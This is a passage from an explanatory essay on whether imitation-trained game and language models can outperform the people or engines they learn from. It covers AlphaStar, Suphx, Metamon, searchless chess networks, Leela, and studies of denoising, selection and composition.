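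| Imitation, then further training on the best players' wins | 1485 |
| Best offline reinforcement learning (with search) | 1578 |
| AlphaStar's imitation stage, with a separate network for each race | 1545 |
| AlphaStar's final version | 2968 |

The Elo formula predicts that the best offline program would score about 76% against plain imitation. But it was only about level with AlphaStar's imitation stage, which had the advantage of specialising in one race at a time. It was almost 1,400 Elo points behind the version of AlphaStar that had also trained by playing games.

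Most offline methods did worse than imitation, and some never won a game against the weakest opponent. The successful ones first estimated how well the recorded players would do from each situation, then used those estimates to improve on the players' decisions once. When Mathieu and colleagues tried to repeat the improvement, the programs increasingly chose actions whose value they had overestimated. Training a network to imitate and then giving it a win as the target result also failed to beat ordinary imitation.

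The study also tested whether imitating only the best players works better. A network trained on everyone in the data won 84% of its games against a built-in opponent. One trained only on players rated above 6000 won 65%, and one trained only on those players' wins won 51%, because it had far fewer games to learn from. Training on everyone and then on the best players' wins gave 89%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised the win rate of the network trained only on the full data to 88%, so denoising helped here too, but by much less than needed to match the best demonstrators.

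### Mahjong and Pokémon

Mahjong adds luck and more hidden information, since none of the four players can see the others' tiles. Microsoft's program Suphx learned from the games of top players on Tenhou, a Japanese mahjong site, and then improved through self-play. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) report in *Suphx* that, after the imitation stage, the program predicted which tile a person would discard 76.7% of the time. They compared this version with later ones over a million simulated games and found that self-play made the program clearly stronger.

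On Tenhou, the finished version of Suphx had a stable rank of 8.74, a measure of long-run performance. Human players who had reached the site's tenth dan averaged 7.46 in the same room. Suphx finished last in 18.7% of its games, compared with 20.5% for those players, and avoiding last place matters a lot in Tenhou's scoring.

Li and colleagues give no Tenhou rank for the imitation stage. The nearest substitute is the stable rank of 6.64 held by NAGA, another neural-network program, which did not use reinforcement learning at the time. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that NAGA later reached tenth dan as well. But that is its peak rank, and a lucky run can lift a player above their usual level. More than 100 people had also reached tenth dan by 2020.

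In competitive Pokémon battles, two players choose their moves at the same time and learn about each other's teams only as the battle goes on. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes Metamon, a system built from 475,000 human battles dating back to 2014. The records show each battle as a spectator would see it, so the researchers had to reconstruct what each player knew at each turn, which included guessing about Pokémon that never appeared.

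The demonstrators ranged from casual players to experts. Imitation produced a weaker player than offline reinforcement learning from the same battles. The best program trained on human games alone had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a random opponent on the site, depending on the version of the game, so imitation alone was probably no better than an average player. Adding millions of recorded games between programs raised the estimate to 64% to 80%, which placed the final program in the top 10% of active players. The best human players have a 74% to 90% chance.

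The extra games helped most when they looked unlike human ones. A program that played recent versions of itself with realistic teams became much better at beating itself but did not improve consistently against people, whom it played as if they were copies of itself. Using unusual teams avoided that mistake. Even the later versions sometimes made nonsensical decisions in long battles, especially against rare teams or strategies. An imitator's errors would be expected to build up in this way once a game becomes unfamiliar.

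### When good play has to be unpredictable

Denoising rests on the idea that a position has a best move and that other choices are mostly mistakes. This is reasonable in chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. In games where players hide information or move at the same time, a good move can become a bad one once the opponent expects it.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose the players in a record choose rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who has noticed this plays paper every time. Counting a draw as half a point, paper scores 0.40 + 0.30/2, or 55%, against a faithful copy. The table gives the result at other temperatures:

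| Temperature | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Score of an opponent who always plays paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 32% | 32% | 52% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 26% | 26% | 60% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a temperature near 0, the copy always plays rock and loses every game to an opponent who always plays paper. Always playing rock doesn't help it against the players in the record either, because rock scores exactly 50% against them. The only strategy that no opponent can exploit is to play rock, paper and scissors at random, each a third of the time, so a higher temperature makes the copy safer in this game. In a real game, a higher temperature would also bring back the blunders that a low temperature removes.

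A network cannot distinguish mistakes from deliberate variation by move frequencies alone. A 40/30/30 split among three moves may mean that 60% of the players went wrong in a chess position, but in rock-paper-scissors it means that they were varying their play, as they should. Sampling at a low temperature favors the most common move in both cases.

Using the recorded results does not solve the problem either. Paper has the best results against the players in the record, so a learner that picks the highest-value move will always play paper, and it will lose every game once an opponent switches to scissors. Ordinary self-play can also cycle, as Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains, with a program that favours rock giving way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. AlphaStar's league kept old versions as opponents and trained some programs specifically to find weaknesses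 in the main ones.

A faithful copy at temperature 1 can be harder to exploit here than the players it learned from. Suppose the same record came from 100 players, of whom 40 always play rock, 30 always play paper and 30 always play scissors. Anyone who knows which throw a player always makes can beat that player every time. But a copy that draws each throw afresh from the whole record loses only 55% to 45%, even to an opponent who knows its frequencies. The copy therefore does better against its worst opponent than any demonstrator does against theirs. The averaging proof does not rule this out, because it assumes fixed rewards for each decision, and here the reward depends on an opponent who adapts. The advantage disappears if the copy can see a player's earlier throws, since it will then learn to continue a run of rocks with another rock.

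The StarCraft studies largely did not test this weakness. Vinyals and colleagues hid AlphaStar's identity from its opponents, and they note that their test does not directly measure how well people could exploit it in repeated games. Mathieu and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to 0.8 helped their imitators against a built-in opponent, but that opponent could not study them and adapt.

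In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves together, false messages give opponents another way to exploit an imitator. When a player in a human game thanks a rival for agreeing to leave Paris, the rival has usually agreed to do so. A network that predicts moves from conversation will learn that a retreat follows such thanks, so an opponent can cause the retreat by sending the same message when there was no agreement.

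The researchers at Meta who built Cicero, a program that negotiates in English, recognised this danger. Cicero used imitation to help predict what the other players would do, but it chose its own moves by planning, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. In 2022 they reported that it had ranked in the top 10% of people who played more than one game in an online league. Two years earlier, a program from the same company for the version of Diplomacy without negotiation had combined an imitation network with a search one turn ahead, and ranked in the top 2% on a popular site. Both programs combined imitation with planning, so their ranks do not measure the strength of imitation alone.

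### Did any imitator beat its best demonstrators?

| Game and program | Demonstrators | Imitation alone | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, AlphaGo | Amateurs of 6 to 9 dan | Roughly 2 dan | Won over 80% of games against the imitator |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar | Top 22% of players | Above 84% of players | Above 99.8% of players |
| Mahjong, Suphx | Top players on Tenhou | No published rank against people | Stable rank of 8.74, against 7.46 for top players |
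| Pokémon, Metamon | Players of all levels | Weaker than offline reinforcement learning | In the top 10% of players |

AlphaStar is the clearest case of imitation failing to exceed the players it learned from, because its imitation stage and those players were rated on the same scale. The estimate for AlphaGo also suggests that imitation fell short, but the evidence is less direct. The published mahjong and Pokémon studies do not compare the imitation stage with its best demonstrators. Suphx, a mahjong system, surpassed most of the top players on the site it had learned from, but only after self-play.

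These results fit those of the strongest Maia bot, which also plays below the players it learned from. They are also consistent with the success of the chess model trained on players rated below 1000, because AlphaGo, AlphaStar and Suphx learned from players deliberately chosen for their strength, who make fewer lapses for a vote to remove. To repeat the chess experiment in StarCraft, someone would have to train an imitator only on weak players and rate it against them. The data exist, since Mathieu and colleagues discarded the games of the lower 78% of players.

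## Does grandmaster-level chess without search show a student beating its teacher?

Grandmaster-level chess without search does not show a student beating its teacher. The network built by Ruoss and colleagues learned from the engine Stockfish 16 and is rated about 400 points below it against the same opponents. The network does outplay nearly everyone whose games supplied its training positions, but it did not learn to play from them. Later networks play better without search, and a short period of self-play improved one of them slightly, but no published comparison shows a searchless network outplaying the search it learned from.

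### Learning from an engine's evaluations

The 10 million Lichess games contain about 530 million different positions. Stockfish expresses an advantage in centipawns, which the researchers converted to a chance of winning with the formula

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)).

An advantage of one pawn becomes a 59% chance of winning, and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75%. A forced mate counts as 100%, however many moves it takes. Evaluating every legal move in the training positions one at a time would take Stockfish about 24 years.

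Human game records show only what happened after the moves people chose, while Stockfish's evaluations cover about 29 moves per position, including those nobody played. The network trained on them therefore avoids the main difficulty of offline reinforcement learning, estimating the value of untried moves.

The largest network has 270 million weights. Given a position and one candidate move, it predicts which of 128 equal bands contains the engine's estimate of the winning chances. The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance on average, without examining the opponent's replies.

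Stockfish does help in some won games. Every forced mate has the same value, so the network can switch between winning plans without finishing the game. When the network predicts a chance of winning above 99% for each of its five best moves, and Stockfish's evaluation confirms this, the program plays Stockfish's choice. The network doesn't receive the earlier moves, so the program also checks whether its next move would cause a draw by repetition.

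### Why 2895 does not beat 2713

The network's rating against people is higher than its teacher's rating against programs, which makes it easy to conclude that the student is stronger.

| Player | Lichess rating against people | Lichess rating against programs | Rating in the researchers' tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 270-million-weight network | 2895 | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
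| Its teacher: Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move | – | 2713 | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds for the whole position | – | 2940 | 2935 | 100% |

In Lichess games against other programs, the student's rating is 414 points below its teacher's, so it should score about 8% against its teacher. The teacher's Lichess rating comes from only 30 games, but the tournament had 400 games between each pair of players and gave almost the same gap. Nobody measured the teacher's rating against people.

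The teacher is also weaker than Stockfish can be, because the labelling method makes the engine spend as long on hopeless moves as on promising ones. With about the same total time, but able to divide it unevenly among the moves, the engine gained 227 points.

The researchers offer three explanations for the difference between the network's two ratings: people resign early, the ratings come from separate pools of players, and programs punish tactical mistakes. The games give some support to the third. Chess masters who reviewed them described an aggressive style with frequent sacrifices. In one game, the network made a piece sacrifice that Stockfish judged unsound, but its human opponent blundered six moves later. When the network lost to a program, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder. In another game, it gave up a rook for a knight and rated its own position as better, while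 Stockfish rated the other side as better. The masters agreed with Stockfish, and one move later the network's rating did too.

A third set of games gave different ratings again. *CHSM8* (2026) tested the three networks of Ruoss and colleagues against Stockfish. It rated the largest at 2505 and the middle one, which has half as many weights, at 2584, whereas the largest was 40 points ahead in the original tournament. It rated Karvonen's text model, which had reached about 1500 in earlier tests, at 1873.

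Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to call such networks "master" rather than "grandmaster". They point out that the grandmaster claim rests on fast online games, where ratings run high, and on matches between programs. The only other record they found is a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Five games cannot show which word fits, since a 2400-rated player would expect to score 4.2 points against that opponent and a 2700-rated player 4.8. Nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where people have much longer to find a refutation.

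### Why copying the engine's choice works less well

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three things a network could learn from the engine. They used their smallest design, with 9 million weights, and positions from one million games. The Elo columns show each network's lead over the one that copied the engine's chosen move.

| What the network learned to predict | Puzzles solved | Agreed with the engine's choice | Elo lead, same games | Elo lead, same number of labels |
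|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | 492 | 252 |
| The value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | 257 | 264 |
| The engine's chosen move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Oddly, the network trained to make the engine's choice made it less often than the two that learned values.

Training on move values works better partly because it provides more data. A million games yield 1.6 billion move values but only 55 million chosen moves. When each network learned from 40 million labels, the advantage of move values over position values disappeared, and their advantage over behavioural cloning fell by about half. The amount of data doesn't explain the remaining advantage over behavioural cloning.

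The researchers' main hypothesis is that a chosen move carries less information than a value. Suppose that after 1.e4 e5 2.Qh5 the engine chooses the knight move 2...Nc6. A network trained only on this choice gets no indication that the pawn push 2...g6 loses a rook while some other replies are only slightly worse than the knight move. Training on values would give it that information. If two moves are equally good, the labelling method picks one arbitrarily, and the cloning network has to fit that choice too. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that learning from the engine's preferences over all moves would close most of the remaining gap, but they did not test this.

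### How a network can approximate a search

A search can examine more moves when a position is difficult, but the network always performs the same number of operations because it has a fixed number of layers. Training has to turn the results of many searches into patterns those layers can recognise, along with any short calculations they can perform. Among networks with the same number of weights, one with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, one with eight solved 79.5% and one with sixteen solved 81.3%. Increasing the depth to 32 layers brought no further improvement.

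The best evidence of calculation inside such a network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Its network learns from games played with search but can choose moves without it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested whether the network's choice of move depends on what it would play next. The researchers replaced the network's internal information about one square at a time with information from a slightly altered position. In tactical puzzles, the probability the network gave to the correct first move depended unusually strongly on the information about the square where the same player's next move would land. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead and about alternative lines, though the results varied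 greatly between positions.

This calculation doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move a Leela network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. Its playing strength rose from 609 after the first layer to 1117 after the twelfth and 2268 after the last. For thousands of puzzles, however, an intermediate layer found the solution but the final output was wrong. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and the final choice was usually a quieter move. Reducing the network's preference for safe play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

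Without search, a network can rank another move above an immediate checkmate. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which a stronger Leela network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The paper attributes this to features that gave too much weight to defensive concerns involving the pawn on g2, which pushed the network towards a more cautious move. A search one move deep would have found the mate.

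Tests on unusual positions show how much a student depends on familiar patterns. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting pieces behind the pawns, the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network against programs fell from 2054 to 1539. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million weights to copy Stockfish's chosen moves. They removed certain kinds of position from the training data, such as those where one side has three queens, and then tested the network on them.

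| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreed with the engine's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one kind than a player starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Fischer random starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and four rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's knowledge of how pieces move clearly carried over to unfamiliar boards. Its judgment carried over less well, although the starting positions understate that judgment because they offer many good moves. In whole games, which give a better comparison, the network finished between levels 2 and 3 of Stockfish at ordinary chess but below level 1 at Fischer random chess. Stockfish can run the same search from any position, while the network has only what it learned from the results of earlier searches.

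This network fell far short of the engine it copied. It reached only about 1550 on Lichess, in very fast games, although it had as many weights as the network that reached 2895 and learned from the same engine. The two ratings come from different time controls and opponents, but the gap is consistent with cloning's weaker results in the controlled comparison.

### Leela's Chessformer

Monroe and colleagues built a version of Chessformer for playing strength. Its teacher was Leela, searching 600 positions per move. The 191-million-weight network learned to predict how Leela's search was divided among the legal moves and who won the game. It reached a rating of 2374 when it chose a move in a single pass and 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues rates 2299 on the same scale and needs about 56 times as much computation per move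 as the single-pass version.

Monroe and colleagues did not play the student against the exact search that taught it, but other results suggest a large gap between them. Ruoss and colleagues rated an earlier Leela network at 2292 without search and 2858 with a search of 400 positions. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network was rated 1658 without search and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. A smaller student of that network reached 2873 with the same amount of search, well below its teacher.

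The comparison changes when the student has its own search. Monroe and colleagues found that Chessformer raised the full engine's strength by more than 100 points over a version with an older type of network, and Leela went on to win three computer tournaments in which Stockfish competed. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela among full engines in April 2026. AlphaZero's method repeats a cycle in which a network guides a search that plays better than the network alone, learns from that search, and then guides a stronger one. A student can overtake its teacher through this cycle, but it needs search and new games.

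A network without search can judge some positions better than an engine that searches. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. The paper's network gave the only saving move a probability of 92.8% and rated a draw the most likely result. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as a winning advantage, as it did for over 100 more moves. But Stockfish was not this network's teacher, and a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations would probably learn to misjudge fortresses too.

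### Self-play after imitation

Miłosz and colleagues argue that the number of visits a search gives each move is a poor target for a network that will play without search. Leela's kind of search repeatedly selects the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average result found so far, P(a) is the network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as a move is visited more, so the search returns to plausible moves it has examined less. For example, if only two moves matter, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and average results of 0.6 and 0.5, and c is 2, then about 120 of 600 visits go to the worse move.

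When a fifth of the visits go to a worse move, the search still plays the most-visited move, but a student that copied the visit counts perfectly would play the worse move one time in five at temperature 1. The Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues studied had a rating of 1367 at temperature 1 and 2268 at a temperature near 0. Most of this gain presumably comes from removing variety that the search adds by design, so it brings the student closer to its teacher's strength but not beyond it.

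A low temperature doesn't solve every problem with the target. A sharp sacrifice may be the best move for a player who can calculate the follow-up but a poor one for a player who can't. The training games also contain positions that a searching player reaches, but a weaker player without search will reach different ones. This is the compounding-error problem that Ross and Bagnell analysed.

Sandmann and colleagues give evidence that the training target doesn't explain all of the network's errors. In nearly all the puzzles where the network abandoned a solution it had found, Leela's search would put almost all its weight on that solution, so the target was right and the network failed to reproduce it.

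To improve the network beyond imitation, Miłosz and colleagues had it play 1,024 games at a time against itself without search and rewarded it for good results. They updated its weights 2,000 times and penalized it for abandoning moves that the original network rated highly. When they trained it without a penalty or bonus to preserve variety, it put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence for the first two moves by each side.

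| Training after imitation | Puzzles solved | Puzzles rated 2400 or above | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 60.0% | – |
| Self-play with the penalty, variable temperature | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 ± 8 |
| Self-play with the penalty, temperature 1 | 94.7% | 62.2% | +17 ± 8 |
| Self-play with a bonus for varied moves, variable temperature | 94.9% | 62.3% | −6 ± 8 |
| Puzzle solutions only, no self-play | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 ± 9 |

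Puzzle-solving clearly improved, but playing strength rose only slightly. The best version scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. Luck probably accounts for some of that lead, because this version was the best of many trained with different settings, each only once.

The network trained only on puzzle solutions improved most at puzzles but won 169 of 1,000 games against the original and lost 730. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the losses to training on positions unlike those the network reaches in its own games. Every puzzle also has a winning move, so the network may have learned to choose brilliant moves where an ordinary game requires a quiet one. Its poor results in games are a reason to trust the Elo comparison of training targets more than the gap between 83.3% and 65.7% on puzzles.

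Self-play mostly corrected near misses. The right move was the original network's second choice in 71% of the positions it got wrong, and self-play with the penalty and a variable temperature fixed 29% of those positions. It fixed none of the 390 positions in which the original network gave the right move a probability below 5%. These 2,000 adjustments therefore reordered moves that imitation had already made likely. Much longer self-play can do more, as AlphaGo Zero showed by starting from random moves.

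### Could a student remove an engine's mistakes?

An engine with 50 milliseconds per move makes mistakes, and a student could in principle benefit from averaging them out. The effect can be very large when errors are random. *Who Said What* (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after changing 80% of the training labels to a wrong digit. The network was wrong on only 8.23% of new images. For each digit, the correct label still appeared 20% of the time and each wrong one only about 9%, so the correct label was the most common.

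The noise in the labels was an obstacle there. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports an image classifier that outperformed the teacher whose labels it learned from, but adding noise to the teacher made the results worse. Making the student's own task harder, for example by distorting its images, improved them. The student also learned from correctly labeled images, so the teacher was not its only source. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which trained strong models on weaker models' labels, likewise found no benefit from adding random noise to the labels.

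Stockfish's mistakes are only partly random. A search that stops too early tends to misjudge the same kinds of position, and a student will learn those misjudgments. The labelling method added another consistent error. Stockfish kept its stored results from one move to the next when evaluating a position, so it evaluated the first moves less accurately than the later ones.

Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a better teacher would produce a better student by giving Stockfish more time to label the training positions. With 50, 100, 200 and 500 milliseconds per evaluation, the students solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of 1,000 puzzles. Differences this small could easily be chance. Extra time may not have helped because the students had already averaged out most of the random error in the faster evaluations, or because such a small network could not make use of more accurate ones. The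 experiment does not show which explanation, if either, is correct.

Goldberg's models beat the clinicians they imitated because their consistency helped them more than their lack of the clinicians' insight hurt them. The balance is less favourable for a student of Stockfish, because the engine is already much more consistent than a clinician and the student loses most of the engine's ability to calculate the current position.

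Stockfish at one of its low levels, which deliberately mix in inferior moves, would be a more promising teacher. If those moves vary enough, the most common move in each kind of position should often be the one the engine would play at full strength. A large network that learned to pick that move could well beat the weakened engine, much as the 1000 model beat the players it learned from. None of these studies tried this. Even if it worked, the student would be recovering moves that Stockfish already picks at full strength.

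## Can imitation produce knowledge that no single demonstrator had?

Imitation can produce knowledge that no single demonstrator had, at least when several demonstrators each had part of it. In experiments by Abreu and colleagues, a language model answered questions that required a fact known to one simulated expert and a second fact known to another. People disagree about whether imitation could also find things that all the demonstrators together could not have worked out. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are new knowledge, but at least some of those systems had training beyond imitation.

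### Answers from the people who know

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to outperform each of its sources: denoising, selection and composition. In selection, the model answers each question as the people who know the subject would. In composition, which they call skill generalization, the model combines facts that different people know into an answer that none of them could give.

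Selection is probably the most familiar of these. A chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, although hardly anyone is an expert on all three. Most people who write about cryptography know something about it, so a network that predicts how a text on cryptography continues is mostly imitating them. This works without author labels, because the subject of a question indicates who is likely to answer it.

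For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues give a condition that must hold if a faithful copy is to beat them both. Let g(a|x) be the probability that an answer to question x in the record came from expert a, and let r_a(x) be the average reward of that expert's answers. The condition is

average over x of [r_a(x) − r_b(x)] · [g(a|x) − g(b|x)] > 0.

This condition means that experts must contribute more often to the questions they answer best. To prove it, we compare the copy with each expert. The copy differs from expert a only when it answers as b would, so its lead over a is the average of g(b|x)·[r_b(x) − r_a(x)]. Similarly, its lead over b is the average of g(a|x)·[r_a(x) − r_b(x)]. Both leads must be positive for the copy to beat both experts, and adding them gives the condition. If the experts contribute equally to every question, g(b|x) − g(a|x) is always zero and the condition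 fails, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' proof that such a copy cannot beat its best source.

In the earlier example, each of two annotators is right 90% of the time in one half of the positions and 50% in the other. The copy's advantage grows as the stronger annotator in each half supplies more of that half's labels. If that share is s, a copy sampled at temperature 1 is right 50% + 40%·s of the time, which is 70% with equal shares, 74% when s is 0.6 and 90% when s is 1.

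Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success, though. Suppose a physicist answers every physics question and half of all gardening questions correctly, while a gardener gets every physics question wrong and 60% of gardening questions right. Each supplies 80% of the answers in their own field, and the other supplies the rest. The condition holds comfortably, but the copy scores 80% on physics and 58% on gardening. Its average of 69% is below the physicist's 75% because it gives the gardener's wrong answers to a fifth of the physics questions.

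Selection also fails on subjects where the people who talk most know least. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, expects a language model to answer questions about water like a hydrologist, but questions about astrology like an astrologer. In October 2023, he asked GPT-4 for the characteristics of Virgos, and it still gave a matter-of-fact list. He expects the same problem with conspiracy theories and partisan politics.

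Chess players also tend to choose openings they know. A copy that starts from a position in the Sicilian Defence mostly imitates people who play the Sicilian, so in a test covering many openings it might beat players who know only a few of them. When it plays from the first move, it has no such advantage, and its expected score is again the players' average.

### Experiments in an invented world

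Abreu and colleagues tested all three routes using facts that a language model could not already know. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, kept its structure, and replaced the people, places and things in it with fictional ones. Each simulated expert had its own version of this network, with some facts wrong. The researchers generated paragraphs of simple sentences from each expert's version, trained a model on them, and then tested the model by having it complete sentences about the true facts.

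For denoising, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts. In each wrong belief, a random name of the same type replaced the correct one, such as one country in place of another. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model's accuracy exceeded 80% at a temperature of 0. At temperature 1, it stayed close to the experts' accuracy.

As with the handwritten digits whose labels were mostly wrong, 20% is enough because the errors are spread across many wrong answers. With only three wrong answers, each would get about 27 of the 100 votes and the right answer would lose with 20. So the result depends on how many wrong answers are possible and on people spreading their errors among them, which people who share a misconception don't do.

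Shared misconceptions were the reason for studying selection. The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and made each expert more accurate on some than on others. They then set the probability that an expert would write down a given fact to

α·s + (1 − α),

where s is the expert's accuracy on the topic and α measures how closely people keep to what they know. Take one expert who is right 90% of the time on a topic and another who is right 5% of the time. When α is 1, they write down 90% and 5% of the facts that come up. When α is 0.8, they write down 92% and 24%. With enough experts the model was almost perfectly accurate, even though each of them knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, and its accuracy rose with α.

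The rise with α is good evidence that selection helped. But the experiment doesn't isolate selection, because the non-experts' errors were still random substitutions. If each topic had one expert and 100 non-experts like those above, the non-experts would together write over five times as many statements about it as the expert, even with α at 1. The right answer could still be the most common one because the wrong answers would differ from one another. A tougher test would give all the non-experts the same false belief.

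In the composition experiment, each expert knew one topic and made no mistakes. Suppose one expert knows that a certain inventor was born in the town of Merrow, and another knows that Merrow lies on the river Ilse. Neither can say which river flows through the inventor's birthplace. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights on six million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 two-step facts, each combining two facts that a single expert could have known. They then asked it two-step questions that combined facts from different topics.

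| Route | What each expert knew | The model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising, 100 experts | 20% of the facts | Over 80% |
| Selection, enough experts | 1% or 10% of the facts | Nearly 100% |
| Composition, answering directly | One topic | 34% |
| Composition, writing out the intermediate step | One topic | Over 60% |

Naming the river that the record mentions most often, a shortcut that takes no reasoning, scores 20% on the questions that cross topics. The model scored 34%, so if it answered correctly every question that the shortcut does, it solved fewer than one in five of the rest. It knew nearly all the single facts, so it lacked the ability to join them. Accuracy rose steadily with more two-step examples, but individual experts can supply only a limited number. Varying the wording of the single facts raised accuracy to 37%, while varying the wording of the two-step facts had no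 effect.

The biggest improvement came from having the model write out the intermediate step. Once it has written "Merrow", it only has to answer a question about Merrow, which one of the experts could do. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns composition into selection. A model can therefore reach an answer that none of the experts had by combining steps that different experts could have taken.

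Even modest composition could be valuable, because 5,000 topics make about 12.5 million pairs and few people are experts in more than one field. However, each question in the experiment specified which two relations to combine. A researcher usually has to find out which of the millions of combinations is worth trying, and the experiment did not test that. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not capture what they call skill discovery.

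The essay *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* treats models that outperform their experts as support for seeing AI as a new way to organize and coordinate human intelligence rather than as the equivalent of an individual mind. This view reasonably describes selection, and it also reasonably describes composition when the question supplies the plan.

### Filling the gaps between people

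Cunningham gives a longer list of ways an imitator can beat people. Besides removing noise and drawing on specialists, it can interpolate between what different people know, bring better assumptions to the same data, or use knowledge that people have but can't put into words. His most demanding standard is that a model beat whichever person is best on each question. He thinks a model needs at least one of the last three methods to meet it.

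He illustrates interpolation with the height of the land along a line. One person measures 100 metres at one end and assumes the ground is flat. Another measures 300 metres at the other end and assumes the same. If the ground slopes evenly, the midpoint is at 200 metres, so each person's estimate for it is wrong by 100 metres. A model that smoothly joins the two measurements gives the correct height there.

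Whether a language model would do this depends on what the two people wrote. If the record includes their guesses about the midpoint, a faithful copy outputs 100 half the time and 300 the other half, and no temperature setting produces 200. If each of them wrote only about the land they had measured, the network has to make its own estimate, which may well be 200. Here, as in selection, imitation works better when people don't write about what they don't know.

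Better assumptions could matter where records contain a pattern that nobody has noticed. For example, astronomical observations might contain an unrecognized cycle. If a model that had learned the cycle were asked where Venus will be on a certain date, Cunningham expects it would answer as a human of the time would, using the human's mistaken theory. But if it were asked to continue a sentence that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it would give the true position. The model would contain the knowledge, but a user would have to know which kind of request would elicit it.

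People who can judge work better than they can produce it have knowledge they can't put into words. Cunningham cites a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He notes that the comparison may be unfair, because the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. Training a model to earn high ratings is also reinforcement learning, not imitation in the sense used here.

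Cunningham found little evidence that language models had met his highest standard, and no clear example of one accurately answering a question that no human could. Such evidence is hard to find partly because many tests treat human answers as the truth, so a better answer counts as a mistake, as a better move did in the Go tests.

### Why Silver and Sutton expect a ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI has to learn mainly from its own experience to advance much further. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but write that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics and tasks.

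Their practical reason is that they believe the human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out. Their deeper reason is that new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries lie outside what people already understand, so existing records cannot contain them.

They also expect an imitator to inherit its sources' mistakes. A system trained to reason from human thought might have explained a physical problem through spirits 5,000 years ago, through God 1,000 years ago and through Newton's mechanics 300 years ago. People moved beyond each of these explanations by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. Even a sophisticated system that cannot do the same would become an "echo chamber" of human knowledge.

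In their view, ratings by human judges do not solve this problem, because a system cannot discover a better strategy if the judges don't appreciate it. They want rewards to come from an action's consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring program or measured strength for a new material. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with a formal proof system to check its work.

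Silver has since put this view into practice. Huang and Lin announce in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the venture capital firm Sequoia is investing in his new company, which aims to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, with no pre-training.

Their case against imitation is an informed prediction, not a proof. It fits the results in Go and StarCraft, where programs that began by imitating humans became far stronger through self-play. But they treat human records mainly as a store of human beliefs, and records also contain observations that the people who made them could not explain.

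### Is predicting people harder than being one?

A widely discussed argument from 2023 is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can write "8633 = 89 × 97" by multiplying the two primes, but a network that predicts the text from left to right has to factor 8633. Similarly, scientists learn the result of an experiment by running it, while a network predicting their paper has to work out the result in advance. Since better prediction always lowers the loss, the training objective still favors improvement after a network becomes as intelligent as the people who wrote the text.

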